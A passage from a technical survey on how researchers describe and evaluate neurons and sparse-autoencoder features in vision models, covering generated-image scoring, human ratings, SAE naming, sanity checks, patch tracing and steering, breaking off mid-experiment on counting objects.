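Final-layer neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones, so Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying too much on this ranking. Artificial units such as the 85 built to test MAIA can also cover combinations of concepts, but they include only the kinds of function their designers thought of.

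### CoSy: making pictures from the description

A free-text description rarely has a labelled set of images to go with it. *CoSy* creates one with an image generator:

1. Put the description into a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" and generate 50 images with Stable Diffusion XL.
2. Record the unit's activation on these images and on control photographs, usually the validation images of the dataset that the network was trained on. If the unit has one activation per position, take the average.
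3. Compare the two sets of activations.

The first of CoSy's two scores is an inverse AUC, the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the unit more than the control photograph. The second is a mean activation difference in units of the control images' standard deviation,

$$\text{MAD}=\frac{\bar a_{\text{generated}}-\bar a_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}.$$

The developers checked CoSy on 50 output neurons in each of four ImageNet networks. On ViT-B/16, the true class names had an average AUC of 0.99 and a MAD of 13.1, compared with 0.49 and 0.1 for random class names. Generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more than photographs of the same class. Changing the generator's random seed hardly affected the AUC for six classes. The check used only random classes as wrong names, so it doesn't show whether CoSy can distinguish "dog" from "poodle".

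For hidden layers, CoSy compared MILAN and CLIP-Dissect with INVERT, a method that picks the dataset label with the highest AUC. The table gives average AUCs for 50 random neurons near the end of each network. All the networks were trained on ImageNet images.

| Network and layer | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, average pooling | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, features before the classifier | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
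| DINO ViT-S/8, layer 11 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

INVERT probably benefits from choosing its labels by the same kind of score that CoSy uses to rank them. The top two methods swap places between the two ViTs, so a ranking from one network may not hold for another. In ResNet18, all the methods scored worse in lower layers, where they often gave the names of complex things to neurons that seemed to detect simple patterns.

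MILAN's scores are close to chance, but this may be partly due to the image generator. MILAN often produces descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which a generator has no obvious way to draw. A low score can therefore mean that the description is wrong or that the generated images don't match it. *CoSy* argues that a description too abstract to draw is also a poor explanation for people. That is reasonable for "similar patterns" but less so for "white areas", which people can understand and which may be exactly right for a neuron in an early layer.

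The choice of prompt is another source of error. Asking for a close-up produced the images most like natural photographs for ImageNet's objects, while a plain "photo of" worked better for scenes. Even with the close-up prompt, generated images of an ImageNet class were more similar to one another (average cosine similarity 0.89 in CLIP's space) than to real photographs of that class (0.72). A neuron might respond to the generator's typical dog but not to most other dogs, or to something that often appears beside dogs in the generated images.

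Generated images also leave $c$ incomplete. CoSy treats every control photograph as lacking the concept, although some may show it. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that such evaluations therefore use inverse AUC and MAD, which missing labels hardly affect. For the same reason, these scores hardly penalise descriptions that are too narrow. One remedy is to measure precision on generated images and recall on existing ones, then combine the two into an F1 score. Another is to use a separate model to check every image for the concept, including the control photographs.

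### What human raters can measure

People can judge a description without a generator, but most studies have shown them only a neuron's most active images. This is cheap because it measures recall, which requires no labels for the other images. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that measuring the correlation between a single neuron and a description over a whole dataset would cost about $600 with three raters per image.

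Raters also make mistakes. In a trial with five ResNet-50 neurons that had clear labels such as "lizard", they were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. At that rate, one rater looking for the 10 dogs among 1,000 images would find about nine of them and wrongly report dogs in about 129 other images. A majority vote of three raters would reduce the false reports to about 46, if their errors were independent.

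Oikarinen and colleagues reduce the number of ratings needed in two ways. First, they use SigLIP's predictions to choose images that are likely to affect the correlation, and then correct for the uneven sampling. An image that was ten times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling counts for a tenth as much. This achieves similar accuracy with about a thirtieth of the images. Second, they combine the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1 per cent and the 13 per cent error rate, if three raters all report a dog, the probability that one is present is only about 75 per cent. Using the prior reduces the number of ratings by about another factor of five.

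In the study's main comparison of explanations for two vision models, linear explanations fitted best overall, ahead of recent methods based on language models. A linear explanation describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", so it can predict different strengths of activation. However, two of the researchers had developed linear explanations, and one version learns from SigLIP's labels. If SigLIP's guesses also serve as the prior for the human ratings, the ratings could slightly favour that version.

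### Why one unit can have several good descriptions

Some evaluations, including MILAN's, compare a label with a reference description. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this assumes each neuron has one correct description and that someone can find it. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things or to a graphical pattern that has no name. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which studies how parts of a model work together on a task, finds that experts' explanations can be subjective or incomplete. So a label that disagrees with the reference may be the better one.

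The best description of a neuron can also depend on which of its activations the description is meant to cover. Clustered Compositional Explanations, one method that Oikarinen and colleagues review, divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and describes each separately. A neuron could detect poodles in its highest range and curly textures in lower ones. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* raises the possibility that a neuron has no well-defined function. Someone could still describe the images that activate such a neuron most.

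Without a reference, researchers have only the scores, and *DECODE* (2026) notes that these can disagree about the same explanation. For the dog unit, "poodle" scores higher than "animal" on correlation but lower on AUC. Neither label is right, and the more useful one depends on whether a user would rather miss some of the unit's activations or expect too many.

### What the scores cannot detect

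Even a perfect score would not show what caused a unit's activations. If dogs and grass always appear together in the probe images, "dog" and "grass" get the same score on every measure. The scores also ignore the unit's effect on the output. Cutting all its connections to later layers would remove that effect without changing its activations or any score. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this the most significant limitation of their framework. They suggest that an ideal explanation would cover both what activates a unit and how the unit affects the output, possibly in different words.

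## Sparse features and the names given to them

Polysemantic neurons, such as the one that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, may exist because networks have more concepts to represent than they have neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores each concept along its own direction in activation space. The directions can overlap because only a few concepts are present in any one image, but a single neuron then responds slightly to many concepts. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the directions also match things people can understand. If both hypotheses are right, researchers should name the directions instead of the neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one way to find these directions.

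### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE on activation vectors from a model whose own weights stay fixed. For a vector $x$, such as a class token or a patch token, a common version computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j.$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives each of $m$ features a score. The TopK rule keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction $d_j$ by its strength $z_j$, then adds up the results and a learned offset $b$ to rebuild $x$ as $\hat{x}$. There are usually many more features than numbers in $x$. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2$. An older version keeps every positive score and adds a penalty $\lambda\sum_j z_j$ to the loss, which pushes most strengths to zero. Neither version uses concept labels,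 so the features start without names.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, $b$ is zero and $K$ is 1. The SAE has learned the directions "red" at (1, 0), "round" at (0, 1) and "apple" at (0.8, 0.6), and each direction's score is its dot product with the vector.

| Input | "red" | "round" | "apple" | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | **5** | (4, 3) |
| Red car (4, 0) | **4** | 0 | 3.2 | (4, 0) |
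| Reddish ball (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | **3.4** | (2.72, 2.04) |

The SAE reconstructs the first two vectors exactly, but it represents the ball with a weak activation of the "apple" feature, giving a squared error of 1.44. The "red" feature is also inactive for the red apple, because the "apple" feature alone is enough to reconstruct it. Both problems occur in real SAEs.

The usual measure of reconstruction is the explained variance,

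$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than the average vector. In the example it is 0.83.

### Where the names come from

In CLIP's final image vector, a feature's direction lies in the shared text-image space, so words can be compared with it directly. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, give feature $j$ the name

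$$\text{name}(j) = \arg\max_{v}\, \cos\left(d_j,\, T(v)\right),$$

where $T$ is CLIP's text encoder and $v$ runs over the word list that CLIP-Dissect uses by default. This needs no aligner and no images beyond those used to train the SAE. However, $d_j$ is what the feature adds to the reconstruction, while the encoder determines which images activate it, and the two need not match.

Rao and colleagues asked people whether a feature's most active images had something in common and whether the name fitted. Most of this work used CLIP's convolutional ResNet-50. People found the sparse features more consistent and better named than CLIP's own neurons, which CLIP-Dissect had labelled. Features whose directions were less similar to their chosen words had less consistent images, and some had no clear theme. In a small test on scene photographs with labelled attributes, using the named features to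 find the right images worked slightly less well than searching with CLIP directly, with an intersection over union of 18.3 per cent against 22.0 per cent.

The word list also limits the names. Two features were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those phrases to the list gave each feature its own name. When the researchers instead removed "bridge" from the list, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively.

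For other layers and models, researchers can name a feature from the images that activate it, as they do for neurons. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* does this with captions:

1. Cut each image into a grid of 4 by 4 cells and have LLaVA 1.5 describe the textures, shapes and colours in each cell.
2. Take the ten images with the highest average activation. Show the language model Gemma the captions for five of them, with the feature's activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask for the common concept.
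3. Give Gemma that concept and the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in every cell.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real activations.

The correlation, called the autointerpretability score, measures how well the description fits the feature. In one configuration it averaged 0.35, and shuffling the captions reduced it to about zero, so the captions carry information about the features. People who did the same task on images scored 0.51 for a feature that Gemma called "branches" and 0.63 for one called "water", while Gemma scored 0.66 and 0.88. Across 14 images, Gemma's scores correlated with those of the 16 participants at 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. With only two features and a wide interval, the study is weak evidence that the score agrees with human judgement. A low score can also result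 from a poor caption, because Gemma has no access to anything LLaVA leaves out.

### Matching features to annotated concepts

A third approach starts with concepts that people have already labelled in images and looks for the features that correspond to them. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test the SAEs themselves. They trained four kinds of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 features, on the final class tokens of CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2 ViT-S/14. The images came from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes such as "striped breast", and from COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object.

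One feature may cover only part of a concept, so they match each concept to a small group:

1. Choose the feature whose active images best match the images that show the concept, favouring features with few false alarms.
2. Set aside the images that this feature accounts for, and choose the feature that best matches the rest.
3. Stop when another feature no longer improves the F1 score of the whole group, or when the group reaches a set size, usually three.

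The group counts as active if any of its features is active. Suppose 10 images show dogs. A "poodle" feature is active on five of them, and a "terrier" feature is active on four others and on one image of a cat. The "poodle" feature alone has an F1 of 0.67 for dogs, and the group of both features has an F1 of 0.90.

These groups consistently matched the concepts better than single features did. But the "any" rule can only combine alternatives. Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with the example of a striped belly, which one feature represents as stripes and another as a belly. The concept requires both features at once, so a group that is active for either stripes or a belly would not fit it well.

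Larger SAEs have more features to choose from, so even untrained ones produce better matches by chance as their size increases. The researchers therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. For one SAE on CLIP and COCO, using groups of up to ten features, the F1 gain over this baseline was 0.34 with 256 features and 0.40 with 2,048. Taking the ten best individual matches gave gains of only 0.08 and 0.16, because many of those features were redundant. In the main comparison on CLIP, all the SAEs scored well below linear probes trained on the concept labels, so the image vectors contain information that these groups of features don't isolate.

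The F1 score measures only fit, so Klotz and colleagues also tested the input cause. They used the image generator Flux2 to change one attribute of a bird, for instance from a solid to a spotted breast, or to remove one kind of object from a COCO scene. After checks, 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes remained. The test score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

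where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the group matched to the added attribute, counting 1 if it switches on and −1 if it switches off, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. If the added attribute's group switches on in 40 per cent of pairs, the removed attribute's group switches off in 30 per cent, and nothing else changes, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

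The score was near zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, and clearly higher for trained SAEs. This is good evidence that training finds features related to the annotated concepts. But groups matched to attributes that the edit did not target also changed in 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. Faulty edits may explain some of the changes, since a blind recheck rejected about a tenth of the bird pairs that the automatic filter had accepted.

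The two tests sometimes gave conflicting results. With TopK SAEs on CLIP and the bird images, the match improved as the number of features rose to 2,048, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the response fell in the largest SAEs for three of the four SAE types. A good match can also mislead. The four images that most activated one feature matched to "sports ball" all had to do with tennis, but one contained no visible ball.

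Klotz and colleagues conclude that SAEs of moderate size are the most interpretable, but this may not hold for SAEs trained on more images. With two of the four kinds of SAE, reconstruction on the bird test set got worse as the SAE grew, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to a small dataset. The decline in response to edits was also milder on DINOv2, where one kind of SAE did best at the largest sizes.

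### Why the scores disagree

Without annotations, researchers have to judge a feature by its activations alone. Pach, Karthik and colleagues do this in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. Their monosemanticity score asks whether the images that activate a feature look alike to a second vision model. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* gives it as

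$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{l\neq i} a_i\, a_l\, s_{il},$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's activation on image $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{il}$ is the cosine similarity of images $i$ and $l$ in the second model. Pach and colleagues checked the score in an experiment with people. It needs no names, so it can support the claim that a feature has one meaning without showing what the meaning is.

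In Klotz and colleagues' tests on CLIP, the monosemanticity score hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones or from random activations. However, they averaged the score over all the features of an SAE, and they acknowledge that it was designed for single features. Another problem is that the formula above also gives higher scores to features that are active more often. A feature that is fully active on 10 identical images out of 1,000 is as consistent as a feature can be, but it scores only 90/999,000, or about 0.0001.

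*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compares this score with several others on patch tokens from DINOv2, a plain ViT and SigLIP. For each model and dataset, the researchers trained three kinds of SAE with 12,288 features each. The datasets were CUB, 100 classes of ImageNet and the object photographs of Caltech 101. The matching-pursuit SAE chooses its features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained. The table gives the range over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

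| Kind of SAE | Features active per patch, per cent | Explained variance | Monosemanticity | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.003–0.106 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.002–0.058 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.0004–0.015 | 0.28–0.43 |

Every SAE reconstructs its vectors well, but the descriptions predict the activations moderately at best. Monosemanticity and autointerpretability don't correlate noticeably with each other, and neither correlates strongly with reconstruction, sparsity or the other measures of the SAE's structure. The researchers conclude that no single score of this kind can establish that a vision SAE is interpretable.

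That conclusion seems sound, but the low scores are weaker evidence against SAEs in general. The TopK SAEs kept 20 per cent of their 12,288 features active, or about 2,460. This is far more than the 384 or 768 numbers in a patch token, so these SAEs were barely sparse. Klotz and colleagues kept only 32 features active in their main experiments. The matching-pursuit SAEs, with about 100 active features, had the best descriptions in six of the nine combinations, as a supporter of sparse features would expect. But they also had the lowest monosemanticity in all nine, perhaps partly because the formula gives lower scores to features that are rarely active.

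### Random directions and small changes

Scores can also be high for the wrong reasons. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs with versions with random parts. Its main experiments used synthetic data and two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, so the figures below don't apply directly to ViTs.

Each vector of 100 numbers in the synthetic data was the sum of about 20 features from a known set of 3,200. When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with one recovering 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK then recovered 43 per cent of the features, mostly the common ones,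 and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

For the language models, the researchers froze either the SAE's decoder directions or its encoder at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These near-random SAEs came close to fully trained ones, with an explained variance of 0.79 against 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.88 against 0.90 at predicting activations from descriptions. They were at least as good as the fully trained SAEs at changing one fact in the model's output while leaving others intact.

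The completely frozen versions did worse on most tests. Explained variance fell to about 0.6, and the score for editing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.63. But an SAE with frozen decoder directions could match a trained one, with a score of 0.70, at detecting a concept such as sentiment with a single feature. With tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

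The milder version allows more learning than "near-random" suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction. The strong results may therefore show that SAEs need to learn less than people assumed, not that they learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

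For vision, the untrained SAEs in Klotz and colleagues' experiments are one such control. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) provide another in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, using SAEs trained on the class tokens of all 40 layers of a DINOv2 model. For each feature, they list the ImageNet classes that activate it and find the narrowest category in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, that includes them all. The feature's score is the share of that category's ImageNet classes that activate it, so a feature that is active for every kind of whale and nothing else scores 1.

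Of 491,520 sparse features, 479 (about one in a thousand) scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors and none of DINOv2's 61,440 original dimensions. A feature that is active for only one class automatically scores 1. But in layer 36, 90 features scored 1 while covering several classes, including groups such as woodwind instruments and warships. Neither vision study's random controls include an SAE trained around frozen directions, which was the harder comparison on language models.

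Another test is whether the explanation stays the same when the input barely changes. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for tiny changes to a language model's input text that would change which sparse features became active. In most scenarios they succeeded without noticeably affecting the model's own activations, so someone reading the features would see a change in concepts that had hardly occurred in the model.

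The experiments were on language models, but the TopK rule could cause the same thing with images. In the example with two numbers, the vector (3, 0.99) scores 3 for "red" and 2.994 for "apple", so the SAE keeps "red". At (3, 1.01), "apple" scores 3.006, so the SAE keeps "apple" instead. A change of 0.02 in the input has replaced the only concept in the explanation. With a larger $K$, such a switch would affect one feature among many, which might matter less to a reader.

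### What the reconstruction leaves out

Features can be named only for what an SAE reconstructs. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE trained on CLIP's image vectors that left 22 per cent of the variance unexplained. The unexplained part could account for more or less than 22 per cent of the model's behaviour, because a direction with little variance can still decide a classification.

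Olson and colleagues measured the loss more directly by training linear classifiers on the sparse features and on the original vectors. On ImageNet, the sparse features gave slightly higher accuracy than the original vectors, at 83.8 per cent against 83.2 for DINOv2 and 81.9 against 79.7 for CLIP. But on drawings, paintings and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes, using the sparse features lowered accuracy with DINOv2 from 75.2 to 66.3 per cent. The SAEs had been trained on ImageNet photographs, so they probably lost information that is useful mainly for other kinds of picture.

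Rare concepts are especially likely to be missing, since leaving them out adds little to the average error. The synthetic experiments showed this clearly, and Klotz and colleagues found a similar case in the CUB bird photographs. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and none of the four images that most strongly activated the matched features showed any. Features without a clear theme reduce coverage further, because the reconstruction depends on them but a description cannot include them.

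### Why features split, merge and change

Sparsity explains some of the odd features. An SAE can rebuild a red apple with "red" and "round" or with "apple" alone, and sparsity favors the second option because it uses fewer features. A larger SAE has room for more such special cases, so one broad concept may split into many narrow ones, like the two features named "bridges". In feature absorption, the narrow feature takes over some of the broad one's cases. The "red" feature then stops responding to red apples, so its name no longer describes accurately when it activates. Concepts that usually appear together can also merge into one feature, as balls, rackets and courts may have done in the tennis example.

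Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE cannot represent some concepts, however many features it has. They treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to. In a ReLU SAE, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the inputs that activate several chosen features at once form a region without holes or dents. If poodles lie in the middle of the region for dogs, no such combination of features can pick out "dogs other than poodles". The proof concerns what an SAE could represent at best, and a trained SAE may represent less.

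Zhang and colleagues also defend features that seem to mix meanings. They count any set of inputs that activates a feature as a concept, so a feature is polysemantic only relative to the words people have. Some unnamed features may therefore be consistent in ways that no existing word describes. This is plausible, but it does not help someone who needs a description, and it could be used to defend almost any feature.

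Names can also change when researchers train the SAE again. Paulo and Belrose summarise their result in the title *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the mathematical problem often has no unique solution, and their synthetic test shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well even when almost all its directions are wrong. Different random starting values can therefore lead to different sets of features, each with its own plausible names. A feature that reappears in several runs is probably a safer basis for a claim about the model, though it could still have the wrong name.

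Lim, Choi and colleagues trained SAEs on patch tokens, a method called PatchSAE, and described their finding as a "selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation". On this view, adapting a model to a new task changes how it uses its existing concepts more than it changes the concepts themselves.

Morelli and colleagues found much larger changes when they fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder for classification. They applied an SAE trained on the original model to several fine-tuned versions. The last column shows CKA, a measure that compares the arrangement of the image vectors before and after fine-tuning and ignores rotations.

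| Model | Variance unexplained | Share of original features kept | Similarity to original vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuned and original weights averaged | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the vectors | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

After standard fine-tuning, the old SAE reconstructs the vectors worse than a constant would. The drop in CKA shows that fine-tuning did more than rotate the whole space. A rotation alone could break an SAE while leaving the model's concepts intact. With the penalty, the old SAE still reconstructs the vectors almost as well as before, but a third of the active features differ. Good reconstruction after fine-tuning therefore doesn't guarantee that the model still represents an image with the same features. Morelli and colleagues propose controlling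 this during training by penalising features that were inactive for the same image in the original model.

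## Changing the input or the feature to test a description

Most names for sparse features come from the images or patches where the features are most active. Testing whether a name describes the mechanism requires an experiment. Researchers can change the image and see how the feature responds, or change the feature and see how the model's behavior changes. Klotz and colleagues did the first, editing bird photographs to test features of the class token. For features of patch tokens, the location of an activation can be misleading, even though having a location seems to make these features easier to check.

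### Tracing a feature back to its patches

Attention mixes information across the image, so a token in a late layer contains much information from other patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained SAEs on every layer of an open CLIP ViT-L/14 and found features whose most active patches were scattered across the image. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background, so someone naming it from that patch might have called it "floor".

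Their method, CaFE (Causal Feature Explanation), traces the feature's activation back to the input patches. The version that worked best passes the activation backwards through the SAE's encoder and the transformer's layers, dividing it at each step among the inputs that contributed to it, until each patch has a score. For "Despair", the high scores fell on spilled pills, and the researchers report that the feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Another feature, for a "roaring face", is active only when the eyes and nose are present as well as the open mouth.

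These scores are estimates, so Han and colleagues checked them with an insertion test. They add patches of the original image to a blank one in order of their scores and measure how quickly the feature's activation returns. Suppose an image has four patches (floor, wall, pills and face), and the feature's activation is 10 when both pills and face are present and 0 otherwise. If the patches are added in order of activation, starting with floor and wall, the readings are 0, 0, 0 and 10, an average of 2.5. If pills and face are added first, the readings are 0, 10, 10 and 10, an average of 7.5.

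In the actual test, adding patches in CaFE's order restored the feature's activation much faster than adding them in order of activation, in the layers tested. There was a modest gain even for features that were active in the expected place. This is good evidence about which patches matter, but it doesn't test the word chosen to describe the feature. Pills and a frowning face could also activate a feature for medicine or illness, and only new pictures, such as one showing despair without pills, would distinguish these meanings.

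Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and found this problem in a minority of them. Before layer 9, the active patches rarely differed from the traced ones, and the exceptions were features active only at the class token. The share of features with a mismatch peaked at about 14 per cent, in layer 22. So for most features in this model, the active patch is a reasonable guide to the cause.

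### Drawing what a feature adds

Even the right patch leaves several candidates, since colour, texture and shape all occupy the same place. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, separate them by editing the feature and turning the edited tokens back into a picture. If feature $k$ has strength $z_{p,k}$ in patch token $h_p$ and direction $d_k$, the edited token is

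$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, d_k.$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 leaves the token unchanged, setting it to 0 removes the feature, and values above 1 strengthen it. The method edits only the patches that contain most of the feature's activation. It then runs the tokens through the last layer and passes them to a decoder, a separate network trained to rebuild images from patch tokens. The images that activated one bird feature suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but the images might also have shared a tail pose or shown birds in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail brighter and whiter without changing the pose.

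To measure how much such pictures help, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two similar photographs would activate it more. They used 1,000 features, with five pairs of photographs for each. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for bird photographs (NABirds) and ImageNet.

| Evidence about the feature | Birds, DINOv3 | Birds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
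|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Most active images | 66.3 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Most and least active images | 73.0 | 67.9 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| The same, with edited pictures | 74.8 | 69.2 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

Adding the edited pictures to both sets of images helped in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, but never by more than 1.8 points. Including the least active images helped more. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote each description from the most active images, yet the first two rows show that it predicted better from the images than from its descriptions in all eight combinations, so some of what the images show about a feature is lost when a model describes it in a sentence.

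The edited pictures also have a weakness, because they show what the decoder draws when a token moves along $d_k$, whereas the SAE's encoder determines which images activate the feature. Gu and colleagues found that edits moved the target feature's response in the intended direction in only 64.4 per cent of cases. The decoder cannot draw class-token features directly, so they used gradients to find the patch features that influence the class-token feature, then edited these together. For class-token features, the figure was 87.0 per cent.

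### Changing a feature and watching the prediction

The same kind of edit can test a feature's effect on the output. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, do this as follows:

1. Encode a token with the SAE and reconstruct it.
2. Store the reconstruction error.
3. Change the strength of one feature and reconstruct the token again.
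4. Add the stored error back, continue the run, and compare the new output with the original one.

Adding back the error preserves the part of the token that the SAE failed to capture, so only the chosen feature's contribution changes, as in the equation above.

One test used features from layer 11 of CLIP ViT-B/16 and a classifier for 200 bird species. Suppressing the "blue feathers" feature changed the prediction for a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing "yellow feathers" changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing a feature for a black necklace pattern changed it from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler.

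These results test the description better than a fall in the class score would. Removing any important feature lowers the score, whatever its label, but the label "blue feathers" can also be used to predict which species should replace the blue jay. That prediction could still come true by luck. If Clark's nutcracker was already the model's second choice, weakening any evidence for the blue jay might have moved it to first. Suppressing other strongly active features in the same image would show whether they have the same effect. Stevens and colleagues instead present examples they found by exploring the features by hand, and report no success rate across many features.

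They also edited DINOv2, using an added linear layer to label each part of a scene. Suppressing a "sand" feature in every patch changed the sand's label to "earth, ground" and "water" and barely affected other regions. This precision may be partly automatic, because suppressing a feature does nothing in patches where it was already inactive. In another scene, suppressing a feature that seemed to represent "car" also removed a van, which suggests that "vehicle" would have been a better name.

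### Steering a model to describe its own feature

In these experiments a person names the feature and the intervention tests the name. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use the intervention to produce the name. They note that earlier steering experiments, including Joseph and colleagues' work on CLIP's vision transformer, stayed inside the vision model. Their own method needs a vision-language model:

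1. Feed it a plain white image.
2. At one layer of the vision encoder, add the feature's direction, multiplied by a fixed strength, to every token.
3. Ask the language model to describe the highlighted element of the image in one sentence.

The white image contains nothing to describe, so the content of the answer should come from the added direction. This method needs no images beyond those used to train the SAE and tune the strength. In a second version, the language model receives the five images that activate the feature most, and the researchers add the direction to those too.

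Ferrando and colleagues tested the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, using SAEs with 8,192 features each. Their main score, which resembles CoSy's, measures how often a picture generated from the description activates the feature more than a random ImageNet photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. Heatmaps marked the active regions in the example images.

| Source of the description | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
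|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with a white image | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Five most active images | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 |
| Both together | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 |

Steering alone gives the weakest descriptions, but it adds information that the images lack. The score also tests whether a description of what the feature *adds* predicts what *activates* it. On 1,000 features from Gemma 3's middle layer, steering scored 0.691 and random directions of the same length scored 0.439, so the prompt and the disturbance alone cannot explain the result. Steered descriptions also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters, so their quality depends partly on how well the language model expresses what it receives.

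Steering can also correct descriptions that name an animal when the feature responds to the background. For one feature, the descriptions from active images mentioned a bird on a branch, while steering produced a cluster of thin branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues looked for more such cases among the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active regions. For InternVL3, the image-based method with heatmaps named an animal for 125 features that steering described as background. Hiding the inactive patches instead of using heatmaps reduced this number to 19, so a simpler change avoids most of these errors. Adding steering to the heatmap images only reduced it from 125 to 117.

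Image-based descriptions usually scored better on generated pictures when they agreed with the steered descriptions of the same features. Researchers with thousands of descriptions to check could therefore use this agreement to help decide which ones to trust.

### Readable information and used information

Steering shows that a language model can read something from a direction, but the vision model may not use it in the same way, or at all. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, measured the difference between what can be read from a vision model and what the model uses on a simple, controlled task. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count black squares and rectangles on a white grid, from 1 to 10, until it made no mistakes on the test images. They then trained linear probes to read the count from individual tokens, and used activation patching to see which tokens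 changed the answer.

In one experiment, researchers used one image of a square alone and another of the same square with a rectangle. They copied the square's token from the two-object image into the model's run on the one-object image. The answer should have stayed at one because the square was the same in both images, but the model answered two when they copied the token in the middle layers.

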